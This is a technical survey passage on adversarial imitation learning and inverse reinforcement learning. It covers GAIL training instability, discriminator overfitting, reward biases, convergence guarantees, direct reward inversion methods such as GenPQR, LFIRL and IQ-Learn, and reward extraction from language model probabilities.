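*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) reports the same cycling in a generative adversarial network that only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. A penalty on the discriminator's gradients, momentum and extra discriminator updates all narrowed the cycle but didn't end it. A method called optimism did end it, by having each player follow twice its current gradient minus its previous one, which anticipates the opponent's next move. In the $xy$ game with $\eta=0.1$, this leaves about 0.6 of the starting distance to the equilibrium after 100 steps. The proof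 covers games that are linear in each player's choice, so it doesn't apply to neural networks.

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) identified another reason why GAIL's training does not settle. They modelled the training as a system of differential equations and proved that, with an entropy bonus, a perfect match with the expert is not an equilibrium, because the bonus still pushes the policy towards randomness. However, this effect can be too small to explain large swings. In the one-decision example, the weight of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon used would move the resting point only from 80% to 79.96%.

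### A discriminator that separates too well

The discriminator provides a useful signal only while it has some difficulty telling the learner from the expert. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) studied image generators and proved that if real and generated data lie in separate regions, or on thin surfaces that do not line up, a perfect discriminator exists and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on the data. To test this, they trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in under 50 iterations, even when the images looked good.

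GAIL computes the policy's reward from the discriminator's output and does not pass gradients through the discriminator, so the problem is a nearly flat reward. Suppose the discriminator gives one of the learner's actions a 0.001 probability of coming from the expert and a better action 0.002. GAIL's rewards, $-\log(1-D)$, are then about 0.001 and 0.002, and sampling noise easily hides the difference. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the rewards would be 0.51 and 0.69.

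Training the policy more does not necessarily help. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that, with probability 1, two finite samples from the same continuous distribution share no points. A large enough network can therefore separate the demonstrations from the learner's data by memorising them. Arnob saw the discriminator separate expert data from learner data within a few updates, and added a gradient penalty to slow it down.

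However, a balanced discriminator does not guarantee a good policy. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game in which a peg strikes a ball, reports a GAIL run with a discriminator accuracy of 55–60% and a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of pure guessing. Training was numerically stable, but the policy played poorly. The discriminator gave higher scores the closer the peg was to the ball, which is a real feature of expert play but is not enough to win a game.

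### A reward that keeps moving

Most of these learners use a value function to judge their actions, and the discriminator changes the reward while the value function is still adapting to the previous one. In the one-decision example, GAIL's reward for action 1 falls from 0.96 to 0.69 as the learner goes from picking it half the time to matching the expert. If the decision repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always picking action 1 falls from 9.6 to 6.9. A TD update with $\alpha=0.5$ removes 5% of the error, so 60% remains after ten updates, or 95% if the discount factor is 0.99.

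*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem by recomputing a stored transition's reward with the latest discriminator each time the learner reuses that transition. This keeps old rewards out of the updates, but the value function still reflects the earlier rewards it was trained on.

The experimental evidence for this cause is indirect. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) started some policies from behavioural cloning instead of random weights. These policies began well but quickly got worse, and starting this way improved final performance very little in most environments. Orsini and colleagues attribute the decline to updates from a value function and a discriminator that both started with random weights. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

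### Rewards with a fixed sign

GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive. If an episode can end, and nothing more is earned after it does, a learner can profit by putting off the end. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. Against this policy, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns $0.69+0.99\times1.10=1.78$, and the detour earns

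$$0.69+0+0.99^2\times0.69+0.99^3\times1.10=2.44.$$

The reward $\log D$ has the opposite bias. It is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the episode early, for example by falling over. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator recognises the learner easily, so most rewards are negative, which has the same effect.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to treat the end of an episode as a separate state and learn a reward for it. Orsini and colleagues tested this on tasks where episodes vary in length and longer episodes usually indicate better behaviour. The always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives until the extra state was added, which removed its advantage. It had done well largely because it rewarded the robot for staying upright, so a good score on such a task is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything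 about the expert.

### The cost of each reward update

Classical IRL solves a whole reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the worst case is exponential. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and a horizon of $T$ steps, some problems require on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ interactions for the learner to come within half the optimal value of the expert. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a branching tree in which the expert always goes left. A candidate reward may also wrongly reward some other leaf, which the learner then has to search for. With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has more than a million leaves.

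GAIL takes single policy steps instead of running the full search, but it still uses a lot of experience. Kostrikov and colleagues report that it can learn from as few as 200 expert transitions but may need 25 million transitions from the environment. A different policy optimiser reduced this to about 10 million. Their method, which reuses old experience, cut the number of environment transitions by a factor of ten on average.

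Swamy and colleagues shorten the search by starting the learner in states the expert visited in the demonstrations, which makes the number of interactions per iteration polynomial. However, errors can then grow with the square of the horizon, as in cloning, so their practical method, FILTER, can mix these starts with ordinary ones. With 25 demonstrations per task and ten runs of each method, FILTER learned faster than a strong adversarial baseline on four of five tasks. It requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and physical robots usually cannot be reset this way.

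Studies disagree about how much a simpler idea helps: adding expert transitions to the learner's stored experience. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this made learning significantly faster on four control tasks, and the learner reached 90% of expert performance within 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. Orsini and colleagues found only very minor gains. On a simulated humanoid, even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's own hurt performance significantly.

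### Why the loop cannot run offline

Training the discriminator requires state-action pairs from the current policy, because half of its objective is an average over them. A fixed dataset does not contain these pairs. If the discriminator happens to give a high reward for going left from B on the chain, the error persists because an offline learner never supplies a non-expert example of that move. The overestimated Q-value for the move persists in the same way.

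Using the dataset in place of the learner's trajectories changes the question the discriminator answers. Its best output becomes

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho^E(s,a)}{\rho^E(s,a)+\rho^{\text{data}}(s,a)},$$

which compares the expert with whoever produced the data and stays the same however the learner behaves. If the dataset contains only demonstrations, both terms are equal and the output is one half on every recorded pair.

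Kostrikov and colleagues train the discriminator on stored experience, so their method is off-policy, but it is not offline because the latest policy's trajectories are continually added to the store. In principle, each stored pair should be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the store. These weights are hard to estimate, so the researchers omit them, and they found that the method works without them. With a fixed dataset, the gap between the store and the policy could keep growing, and weighting cannot make up for pairs missing from the data.

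### How far tuning helps

Careful engineering often makes the loop work if a simulator is available. The largest test is the 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on ten robot-control tasks, varying over 50 design choices. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every 20th state-action pair. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without regularising the discriminator. On harder tasks, regularisation helped, and ordinary dropout and weight decay did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was about 100 to 300 times lower than the best for the policy.

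Some of these findings depend on whether a human or an algorithm produced the demonstrations. AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from an algorithm, and GAIL's worked best with human ones. Smaller discriminators and more regularisation also worked better with human demonstrations. Most studies use demonstrations from trained agents, so the settings they favour may not suit human demonstrations.

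Luo and colleagues add one penalty term, $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$, to the discriminator's objective to pull its output towards one half. On a simulated four-legged ant, this raised GAIL's average return from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. On the other four tasks, plain GAIL was already within about 5% of the expert, and behavioural cloning matched or exceeded it.

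Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, left the discriminator alone and changed how its output becomes a reward. They had a language model propose 200 formulas and scored each by how closely the trained policy matched the expert on one simple arcade game. For a discriminator log-odds of $x$, the winner was

$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\text{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1].$$

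This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for clearly non-expert behaviour. At $x=-2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random policies, it is 0.002, while GAIL's is 0.13. On the game used for the search, the new reward improved the return by 12.5% over GAIL. Chirra and colleagues also tried both rewards with several discriminator regularisers, using settings from Orsini and colleagues. The table gives average scores on three arcade games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert.

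| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus on the discriminator | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, was the best regulariser overall on Orsini and colleagues' robot tasks. Here it was the worst for GAIL, which did best with no regulariser, so settings that stabilise the loop on one family of tasks may fail on another.

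Finding new settings usually requires the true reward. Orsini and colleagues ranked their agents by it, which is fine for a benchmark, but someone who needs IRL does not have the true reward. In their search, Chirra and colleagues instead measured the distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, but that still requires fresh trajectories from every candidate.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training is worth the effort. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in the same set-up, and their main recommendation in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* was to consider non-adversarial ones. Chirra and colleagues cite later comparisons in which adversarial methods often did as well or better.

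### Two policies for a legged robot

*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tackles the over-accurate discriminator by changing the expert data. Legged robots often learn from recordings of human movement that software has fitted to the robot's body. The fit can leave feet sliding or sinking into the ground, and a discriminator can use these flaws to recognise the recording. PDM, short for parallel-policy distribution matching, trains two policies at once. A tracking policy earns a hand-written reward for following the recording frame by frame. A second policy learns the actual task without seeing the recording. The discriminator compares the two policies' movements, so both sides of the comparison contain only movements that the simulated robot can make.

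Zhang and colleagues compared PDM with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a GAIL-style method that uses the recording directly, on 12 motion clips across three simulated platforms, with three random seeds. PDM's discriminator had the smallest gap between its expert and learner scores on all 12 clips, but PDM followed the motion more accurately than AMP on only seven. The gains were largest for cartwheels and kicks, whose fitted recordings were hardest for the robot to perform. On a physical humanoid, a PDM policy climbed a box 40% taller than the one in the recording. AMP, trained with the same simple task reward, failed to learn the climb in simulation.

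Two further experiments show the limits of a balanced discriminator. In the first, Zhang and colleagues froze a trained tracking policy and added varying amounts of noise to its actions. Without noise, the discriminator soon separated the two policies. At a noise level of 0.05, its loss settled near 0.69, the value expected from guessing, but the task policy was most accurate at a noise level of 0.03. In the second, they gradually replaced the tracking policy's own reward with the discriminator's. The discriminator's reward stayed at about 0.69 even after both policies had stopped performing the motion, because the policies still matched each other.

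PDM also needs more simulator interaction. About half of its 8,192 parallel simulations run the tracking policy, which serves only to supply the discriminator with data and is discarded after training.

### What the convergence guarantees assume

There are conditions under which the loop provably works. The proofs use the notion of regret, which is how much worse a player has done on average than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm drives this average to zero. Let $L(\pi,r)$ be the expert's expected return minus the learner's under reward $r$. The learner tries to make $L$ small, and the reward player tries to make it large. If their average regrets after $N$ rounds are $\varepsilon_\pi$ and $\varepsilon_r$, then

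$$\max_r\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\pi_i,r)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\pi_i,r_i)+\varepsilon_r\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\pi_E,r_i)+\varepsilon_\pi+\varepsilon_r\ =\ \varepsilon_\pi+\varepsilon_r.$$

The first step uses the reward player's regret. The second step compares the learner with the expert's policy, and the last sum is zero because it compares the expert with itself. So a policy that picks one of the $N$ learned policies at random for each episode comes within $\varepsilon_\pi+\varepsilon_r$ of the expert under every reward in the class. In convex problems with suitable step sizes, the regrets shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

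The guarantee applies to the average of the players' positions over all rounds, and individual rounds may still cycle. In the $xy$ game with steps of 0.1, the players are 1.64 times their starting distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps, but the average of their positions is 0.26 times their starting distance from it. GAIL and AIRL normally keep the latest network rather than an average. Averaging the weights of past networks doesn't reliably solve this, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, and a network with the average of their weights may compute a different function.

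The proofs also rely on assumptions that may not hold for neural networks. Swamy and colleagues assume convex, bounded sets of policies and rewards that include the expert's policy and the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that efficient algorithms exist for the convex min-max problem if a no-regret method is available as a subroutine. Their $1/n$ rate concerns only how many demonstrations are needed once the optimisation is solved. With a neural network, the loss is still convex in the reward's values but generally not in the network's weights, which training adjusts. Deep reinforcement learning also does not guarantee that each policy update keeps regret low.

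*C-GAIL* has the same gap between theory and practice. Its stability proof covers episodes cut to a single step and requires a correction to the policy's objective that contains the expert's action probabilities. The learner is trying to find these probabilities, so the practical version omits the correction, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee.

Even where the assumptions hold, these results do not apply to a fixed dataset. The learner has to evaluate each new policy, either by running it in the environment or by computing its performance from known transition probabilities.

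## Can the reward be computed directly from the expert's policy?

Adversarial methods find the reward by comparing the expert with another policy, so they need a learner. If the expert follows the soft-optimal rule of maximum entropy IRL, its action probabilities determine the Q-function up to one unknown number per state, and subtraction then gives the reward without this comparison. An algorithm could therefore fit the policy by supervised learning and compute the reward once.

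### Turning the soft Bellman equation around

For a soft-optimal expert, two equations hold in every state:

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Substituting one into the other and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Demonstrations provide an estimate of $\log\pi$, but they say nothing about $V$. Suppose we pick any function $V$ at all, compute $r$ from the formula, and set $Q=\log\pi+V$. The soft value of a state is then

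$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}=V(s)+\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=V(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So the $V$ we made up is the correct soft value function for the reward it produced, and the expert's policy is optimal for that reward. Kang also gives the converse, that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy can differ only by potential shaping. For a known discount factor and entropy weight, $V$ is therefore the only thing the behaviour leaves open.

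The expert who always goes right on the three-state chain doesn't fit this model, since $\log 0$ is minus infinity. Suppose instead that the expert is soft-optimal for the true reward, which is 1 for each step taken from C. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives values of 11.12, 11.91 and 13.05 for A, B and C, which are higher than before because they include the entropy bonus. The expert now goes right 67% of the time in A, 85% in B and 74% in C. Here are three rewards that explain this policy exactly.

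| Move | Expert's probability | Reward with $V=0$ | Reward if *left* always earns 0 | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, right | 0.67 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| A, left | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0 | 0 |
| B, right | 0.85 | −0.16 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, left | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, right | 0.74 | −0.31 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C, left | 0.26 | −1.34 | 0 | 1 |

With $V=0$, the reward is $\log\pi$, which behavioural cloning maximises on the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this the trivial solution and proves that it is sufficient for comparing policies in the original environment, where shaping doesn't change the differences between their returns. The choice of $V$ matters if the transitions or the discount factor change, or if someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

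### Declaring one action's reward

Economists choose among these rewards by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Kang attributes the proof that this is enough to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Suppose the anchor action $a_0$ earns 0. Putting it into the inversion formula leaves an equation with only $V$ unknown:

$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_0].$$

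This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives $-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ at each step. It has exactly one bounded solution if the anchor's probability stays above some positive minimum. Once $V$ is known, the inversion formula gives the reward of every other action.

On the chain, let *left* be the anchor action. Going left from A stays in A, so $V(A)=1.112+0.9\,V(A)$, and $V(A)=11.12$. Then $V(B)=1.904+0.9\times11.12=11.91$ and $V(C)=1.335+0.9\times11.91=12.05$. The reward for going right in B is $-0.161+11.91-0.9\times12.05$, or about 0.9, which matches the table.

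That reward is unique but wrong, because the anchor sets the reward for going left from C to 0 when it is really 1. If we instead set the reward for *left* to 0 in A and B and 1 in C, the same calculation returns the true reward exactly. The demonstrations fit both choices equally well, so we need outside knowledge to choose the anchor. Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines uses replacement as the anchor and sets its payoff from the cost of a new engine.

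### From a nested loop to two steps

Rust's own algorithm, like classical IRL, solved the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward. Hotz and Miller (1993) avoided this by starting from the observed choices. Kang describes the method as follows.

1. Estimate how often the agent takes each action in each state, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. From each state, simulate an agent that always takes the anchor action, and add up the discounted values of $-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ along the way. The average total is $V(s)$.
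3. Use the log-ratios of the action probabilities to find $Q$ for the other actions, then subtract $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ to get the reward.

This takes much less computation than Rust's method, but the simulation in step 2 needs a model of the environment. The model's errors build up over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and with many state variables, estimating the transitions accurately can take an impractical amount of data.

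Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) replaced the simulation with TD learning on recorded transitions. Kang shows that the simplest version can diverge even on a trivial problem. In this problem, state 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and both states have a true value of zero. The approximation has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for state 1 is $1.98\theta$, so every update there pushes $\theta$ further from zero. Updates in state 2 pull it back, but too weakly to prevent divergence if 99% of the data come from state 1. Refitting the values by regression against a frozen copy keeps the target fixed during each fit, but the repeated fits may still not converge to the right answer.

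Machine-learning researchers developed similar methods in 2020. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, by Kalweit and colleagues, assumes that the expert's action probabilities are proportional to exponentiated Q-values, and recovers a reward after solving the decision problem once. It reports speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over maximum entropy IRL on a grid-world benchmark. DeepPQR, by Geng and colleagues, is a neural-network version of the economists' anchor method.

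*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises DeepPQR to GenPQR, which replaces the single anchor action with a weighted average. The user picks weights $\mu(a\mid s)$ over actions and a target $g(s)$, and requires the average reward $\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$ to equal $g(s)$. Putting all the weight on one action recovers the anchor method. GenPQR has two estimation steps and a subtraction.

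1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state, and take the log of its probabilities, $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)$.
2. Treat $\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)$ as a reward and estimate the Q-function of the policy $\mu$ under it. The paper does this by repeated regression, each time fitting $\hat Q(s,a)$ to that reward plus the discounted average of the previous $\hat Q$ at the next state.
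3. Compute $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b\mid s)\hat Q(s,b)+g(s)$.

The reward can be computed using any classifier and any offline method for evaluating a policy. DeepPQR's value estimate uses only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor action, while GenPQR's regression uses all transitions. In a simulated task with 200 trajectories, where the anchor made up 16% of actions, DeepPQR's mean squared reward error was 2.60 and GenPQR's was 0.91. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor share of 25%, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60, and both rewards had a correlation of 0.73 with the true one. Both methods used the same policy, estimated by AIRL, so these comparisons test how well each method extracts a reward from a policy more than they test a complete offline pipeline.

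The weighted average also lets outside data supply the missing information. In a simulation with 20 actions, one dataset had states and actions but no rewards, and another had states and outcomes but no actions. Together they determine the expert's average reward in each state, which can serve as $g$. With 5,000 trajectories of outcome data, the reward error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action and 2.25 for DeepPQR. A hospital with treatment logs from one source and outcome records from another could in principle do the same, provided both describe the same population and treatment policy.

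### Small probabilities, large errors

The reward contains $\log\pi$, so any error in the fitted policy affects the reward, and the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the fitted policy gives an action a probability of 0.50 when the correct value is 0.51, the log is off by 0.02. If it gives 0.001 instead of 0.011, the same absolute error of 0.01 changes the log by 2.4.

In the chain example, the expert always goes right. Suppose one clone gives *left* a probability of 1% in every state, and another gives it 0.01%. Both fit the demonstrations almost perfectly. With the reward for *left* fixed at 0, the inversion gives a reward for going right of $\ln 99\approx4.6$ for the first clone and $\ln 9999\approx9.2$ for the second. The size of the reward therefore depends on how long the clone was trained. The reward is also the same in all three states, so it favors going right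 everywhere and doesn't show where the goal is.

GenPQR's error bound has the same weakness. It multiplies the error in the log-policy by at least $1+\gamma\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the behaviour of the policy $\mu$. Even with perfect coverage ($C=1$), the factor is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. Converting the classifier's usual error measure into an error in logs introduces a further factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest action probability. The paper suggests clipping tiny probabilities at a floor for numerical stability. With $V=0$, though, a floor of 0.01 gives every action with a probability below it a reward of −4.6, so the choice of floor in effect sets the reward for the actions the expert avoided.

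Even a perfect estimate of $\pi$ is not enough to compute the reward of an action the expert never took, because the formula also depends on the next state. Offline maximum-likelihood IRL and BiCQL-ML use conservatism to handle gaps in the data.

The data also cannot show that the expert was not soft-optimal. Every policy that gives each action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, as the GenPQR paper points out, so the inversion always returns an answer. If the expert's randomness came from tiredness or habit, the recovered reward will encode it as a preference. Even if the expert was soft-optimal, choices alone determine the reward only relative to the entropy weight, because doubling both leaves the expert's behavior unchanged.

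### Learning slopes from a diffusion policy

A classifier works when there are a few discrete actions, but a robot arm has a continuous range of them. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy learns which direction to move a noisy action to make it more like the expert's. That direction approximates the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with respect to the action. Since $V(s)$ does not depend on the action, $\log\pi$ and $Q$ have the same gradient, up to the entropy weight and if the baseline policy is uniform. The diffusion policy therefore approximates the gradient of $Q$ around the expert's actions, and the paper's method, LFIRL, uses this gradient to build the reward.

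1. Fit a Q-network whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and which scores each expert action slightly above its close neighbours.
2. Estimate $V$ by regression on actions from a simple reference policy, such as a uniform one.
3. Slopes leave the overall level of $Q$ in each state undetermined, so fit an offset $b(s)$. Its training objective makes the implied rewards small and sets the value of terminal states to zero. Then fit $V$ again.
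4. Train a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma V(s')$, with $V$ now including the offset.

Each stage freezes the previous ones, so training doesn't alternate between updating the reward and the policy. Including the time to train the diffusion policy, LFIRL took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest rival on each of six simulated tasks, which included mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand. Its learned reward had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true reward, compared with 0.66 for AIRL and 0.47 for an offline maximum-likelihood method. LFIRL had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks.

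LFIRL trains on fixed data, and Chen and colleagues describe it as fully offline. But it doesn't meet the strict demonstrations-only definition, because it needs a second dataset, collected by running the reference policy in the environment. Its performance fell when they cut the demonstrations to a half and then a quarter. They attribute this to having fewer expert actions from which to reconstruct the Q-function.

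The offset serves as the anchor, and removing it worsened results on the tested tasks. The preference for small rewards is still a convention. In the chain table, the squares of the six rewards add up to 6.9 for $\log\pi$, 1.6 for the anchored reward and 2 for the true reward, so a method that picked the smallest reward would choose the anchored one over the true one. LFIRL's high correlations show that its convention suited these six tasks, especially with terminal states to help fix the values, but not that it would suit others.

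### One objective over the Q-function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the inversion inside the training objective instead of applying it to a finished policy. A soft Q-function determines both the policy, $e^{Q-V}$, and the reward, $Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, so the usual min-max problem over the two becomes a single maximisation:

$$\max_Q\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\right]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

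The first term raises the implied reward on the expert's state-action pairs. The second lowers the value of the starting states, which stops the algorithm from raising every reward. The function $\phi$ depends on the regulariser, and a common choice is $\phi(x)=x-x^2/4\alpha$, which penalises large rewards. The objective is concave in $Q$, so with a table of values any local maximum is global, and training avoids the cycling that can occur with an adversary. After training, the reward for a transition is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

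With continuous actions, the log-sum that defines $V$ takes too much computation, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate $e^{Q-V}$. Training then alternates between two networks again, although the policy has a fixed target for any given $Q$.

The online version samples both expert transitions and the learner's own. The offline version drops the learner's transitions. It relies on the fact that $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$ equals the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over the visits of any policy, including the expert. With expert data in both terms, the objective simplifies to

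$$\min_Q\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\right]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)^2\right].$$

The first part is behavioural cloning, and the second penalises the size of the implied reward at the recorded pairs. No term covers states outside the demonstrations.

On the original chain, both parts are at least zero, and both approach zero if $V=0$ everywhere and the policy always goes right. The implied reward is then zero for every recorded move in A, B and C, and strongly negative for going left. A new agent could learn from this reward to follow the expert, but not that C is the goal. The reward could still correlate well with the true one over a mixture of good and bad behaviour, because it penalises the bad behaviour.

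On small offline control problems, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, which requires swinging up a two-link pendulum, from a single demonstration, and came close on CartPole. With one demonstration and access to a simulator, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 233 for GAIL and 5,313 for the expert. Garg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Chen and colleagues later measured an average correlation of 0.53 over their six tasks, and 0.34 on the kitchen task. The tasks and implementations differ, so the lower figures don't disprove the Hopper result, but they suggest it was unusually good. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the recovered reward depends on the environment's dynamics, which makes it hard to reuse elsewhere.

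Training can still be unstable without an adversary. Garg and colleagues found that estimating the starting-state term directly led to overfitting and that one of their regularisers was hard to stabilise on complex tasks. Slowly updated copies of the Q-network helped in continuous control. Al-Hafez and colleagues reported in *LS-IQ* (2023) that these methods generally need a penalty on the implied reward to be stable, and that they often mishandle the states in which an episode ends.

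Random transitions bias the loss. Demonstrations usually contain only one next state for each state-action pair, and Kang shows that squaring an estimate based on one sample adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the next state's value to the loss. If a move leads to values of 8 and 10 with equal probability, the variance is 1 and the extra loss is 0.81 at a discount factor of 0.9. More data of this kind will not remove this bias, and the algorithm can lower the loss by making the two values more similar than they should be.

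### The reward inside a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is the old text with that token added. This transition is known and involves no chance, so the inversion doesn't require estimating where an unseen action leads and has no random-transition bias.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IQ-Learn in this setting. They rewrote its offline loss, per token, as

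$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\left(V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s')\right)^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the inverted reward. With $\lambda=0$ this is standard next-token training, so $\lambda$ controls how far the method departs from cloning. Wulfmeier and colleagues began with brief pure next-token training, then adjusted $\lambda$ to keep training stable. On models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, they found small gains in task performance and more varied outputs, with the clearest gains on mathematics and reasoning. GAIL required additional measures, including a pretrained starting point and extra loss terms.

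Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, extracted a reward from existing models with no further training. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule as a soft-optimal expert. Li and colleagues therefore treat the logits as soft Q-values. With entropy weight $\alpha$ and no discounting, the reward for a token is

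$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

Over a complete response, the value terms cancel except for the one at the prompt. The total reward is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the response plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Of two responses to the same prompt, the one the model was more likely to write therefore gets the higher total. The choice of $V$ affects how the reward is spread over tokens but not which response scores higher.

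This makes total reward sensitive to length. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of −10.5. A response of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-probability of −6.9, so it gets a higher total reward even though each of its tokens is much less likely.

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to choose the better of two responses and guessing would score 50%. The reward computed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 70.2%. The best of four reward models trained on preference data scored 70.1%, and the best of the other training-free methods scored 64.6%. Accuracy varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On the hardest comparisons it was 49.4%. Qwen's developers had also trained this model on human preferences, so the result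 does not show that next-token prediction alone produces such a reward.

They also prove error bounds for reinforcement learning on the extracted reward. If the model's log-probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every token in every context, the extracted and true rewards of an $H$-token response differ by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon$, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The response with the highest extracted reward is therefore at most $2\alpha H\varepsilon$ worse than the one with the highest true reward. For the original model, the corresponding bound grows with $H^2$.

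Both results are upper limits on the possible loss, so a smaller limit doesn't guarantee that the trained model is better. The limits also depend on the largest error over all tokens in all contexts, including contexts missing from the training data, where the log-probabilities are least reliable. In an initial experiment, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The experiment compared the trained model only with the original base model. Li and colleagues note that a second round of training would bring no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward. They also warn that the method may amplify a model's existing biases.

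The effect of training on this reward depends on the entropy bonus. With the full bonus, the optimal policy is the original model, so training changes nothing. Without it, the optimal policy always writes the single most probable response. That helps if the expert's randomness consisted of mistakes, as it may in mathematics, where a problem can have one correct answer and many possible errors. It may help less in creative writing, where much of the variety is deliberate.

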